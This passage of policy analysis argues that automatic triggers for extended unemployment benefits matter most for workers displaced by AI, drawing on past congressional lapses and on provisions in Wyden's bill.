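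Programmes also fail when they depend on Congress acting in time. In June 2010, emergency unemployment benefits lapsed while senators argued over the cost, and about 2.5 million people had lost their payments by the time Congress restored them in late July. The $600 weekly supplement of 2020 ended that July, and Congress did not agree on a $300 replacement until late December. Congress fixed its main grant for poor families at $16.5 billion a year in 1996, and inflation has since removed about half its value. Social Security pensions, by contrast, have risen automatically with prices since 1975.

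Automatic triggers are therefore the part of the larger bills that matters most for people who might lose their jobs in the 2030s. They may also be easier to pass than they seem. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify delay. Triggers make that argument easier to accept, because a benefit that starts at 5.5% unemployment costs little if unemployment stays low. Republicans who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys should also expect the extra weeks of benefits to be rare.

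The minimum standards in Wyden's bill are harder to win support for, since states such as Florida would have to pay more from the first day. If Congress splits the bill to get it through, the extra weeks of benefits are more likely to survive, although they would help most people displaced by AI less than the minimum standards would.
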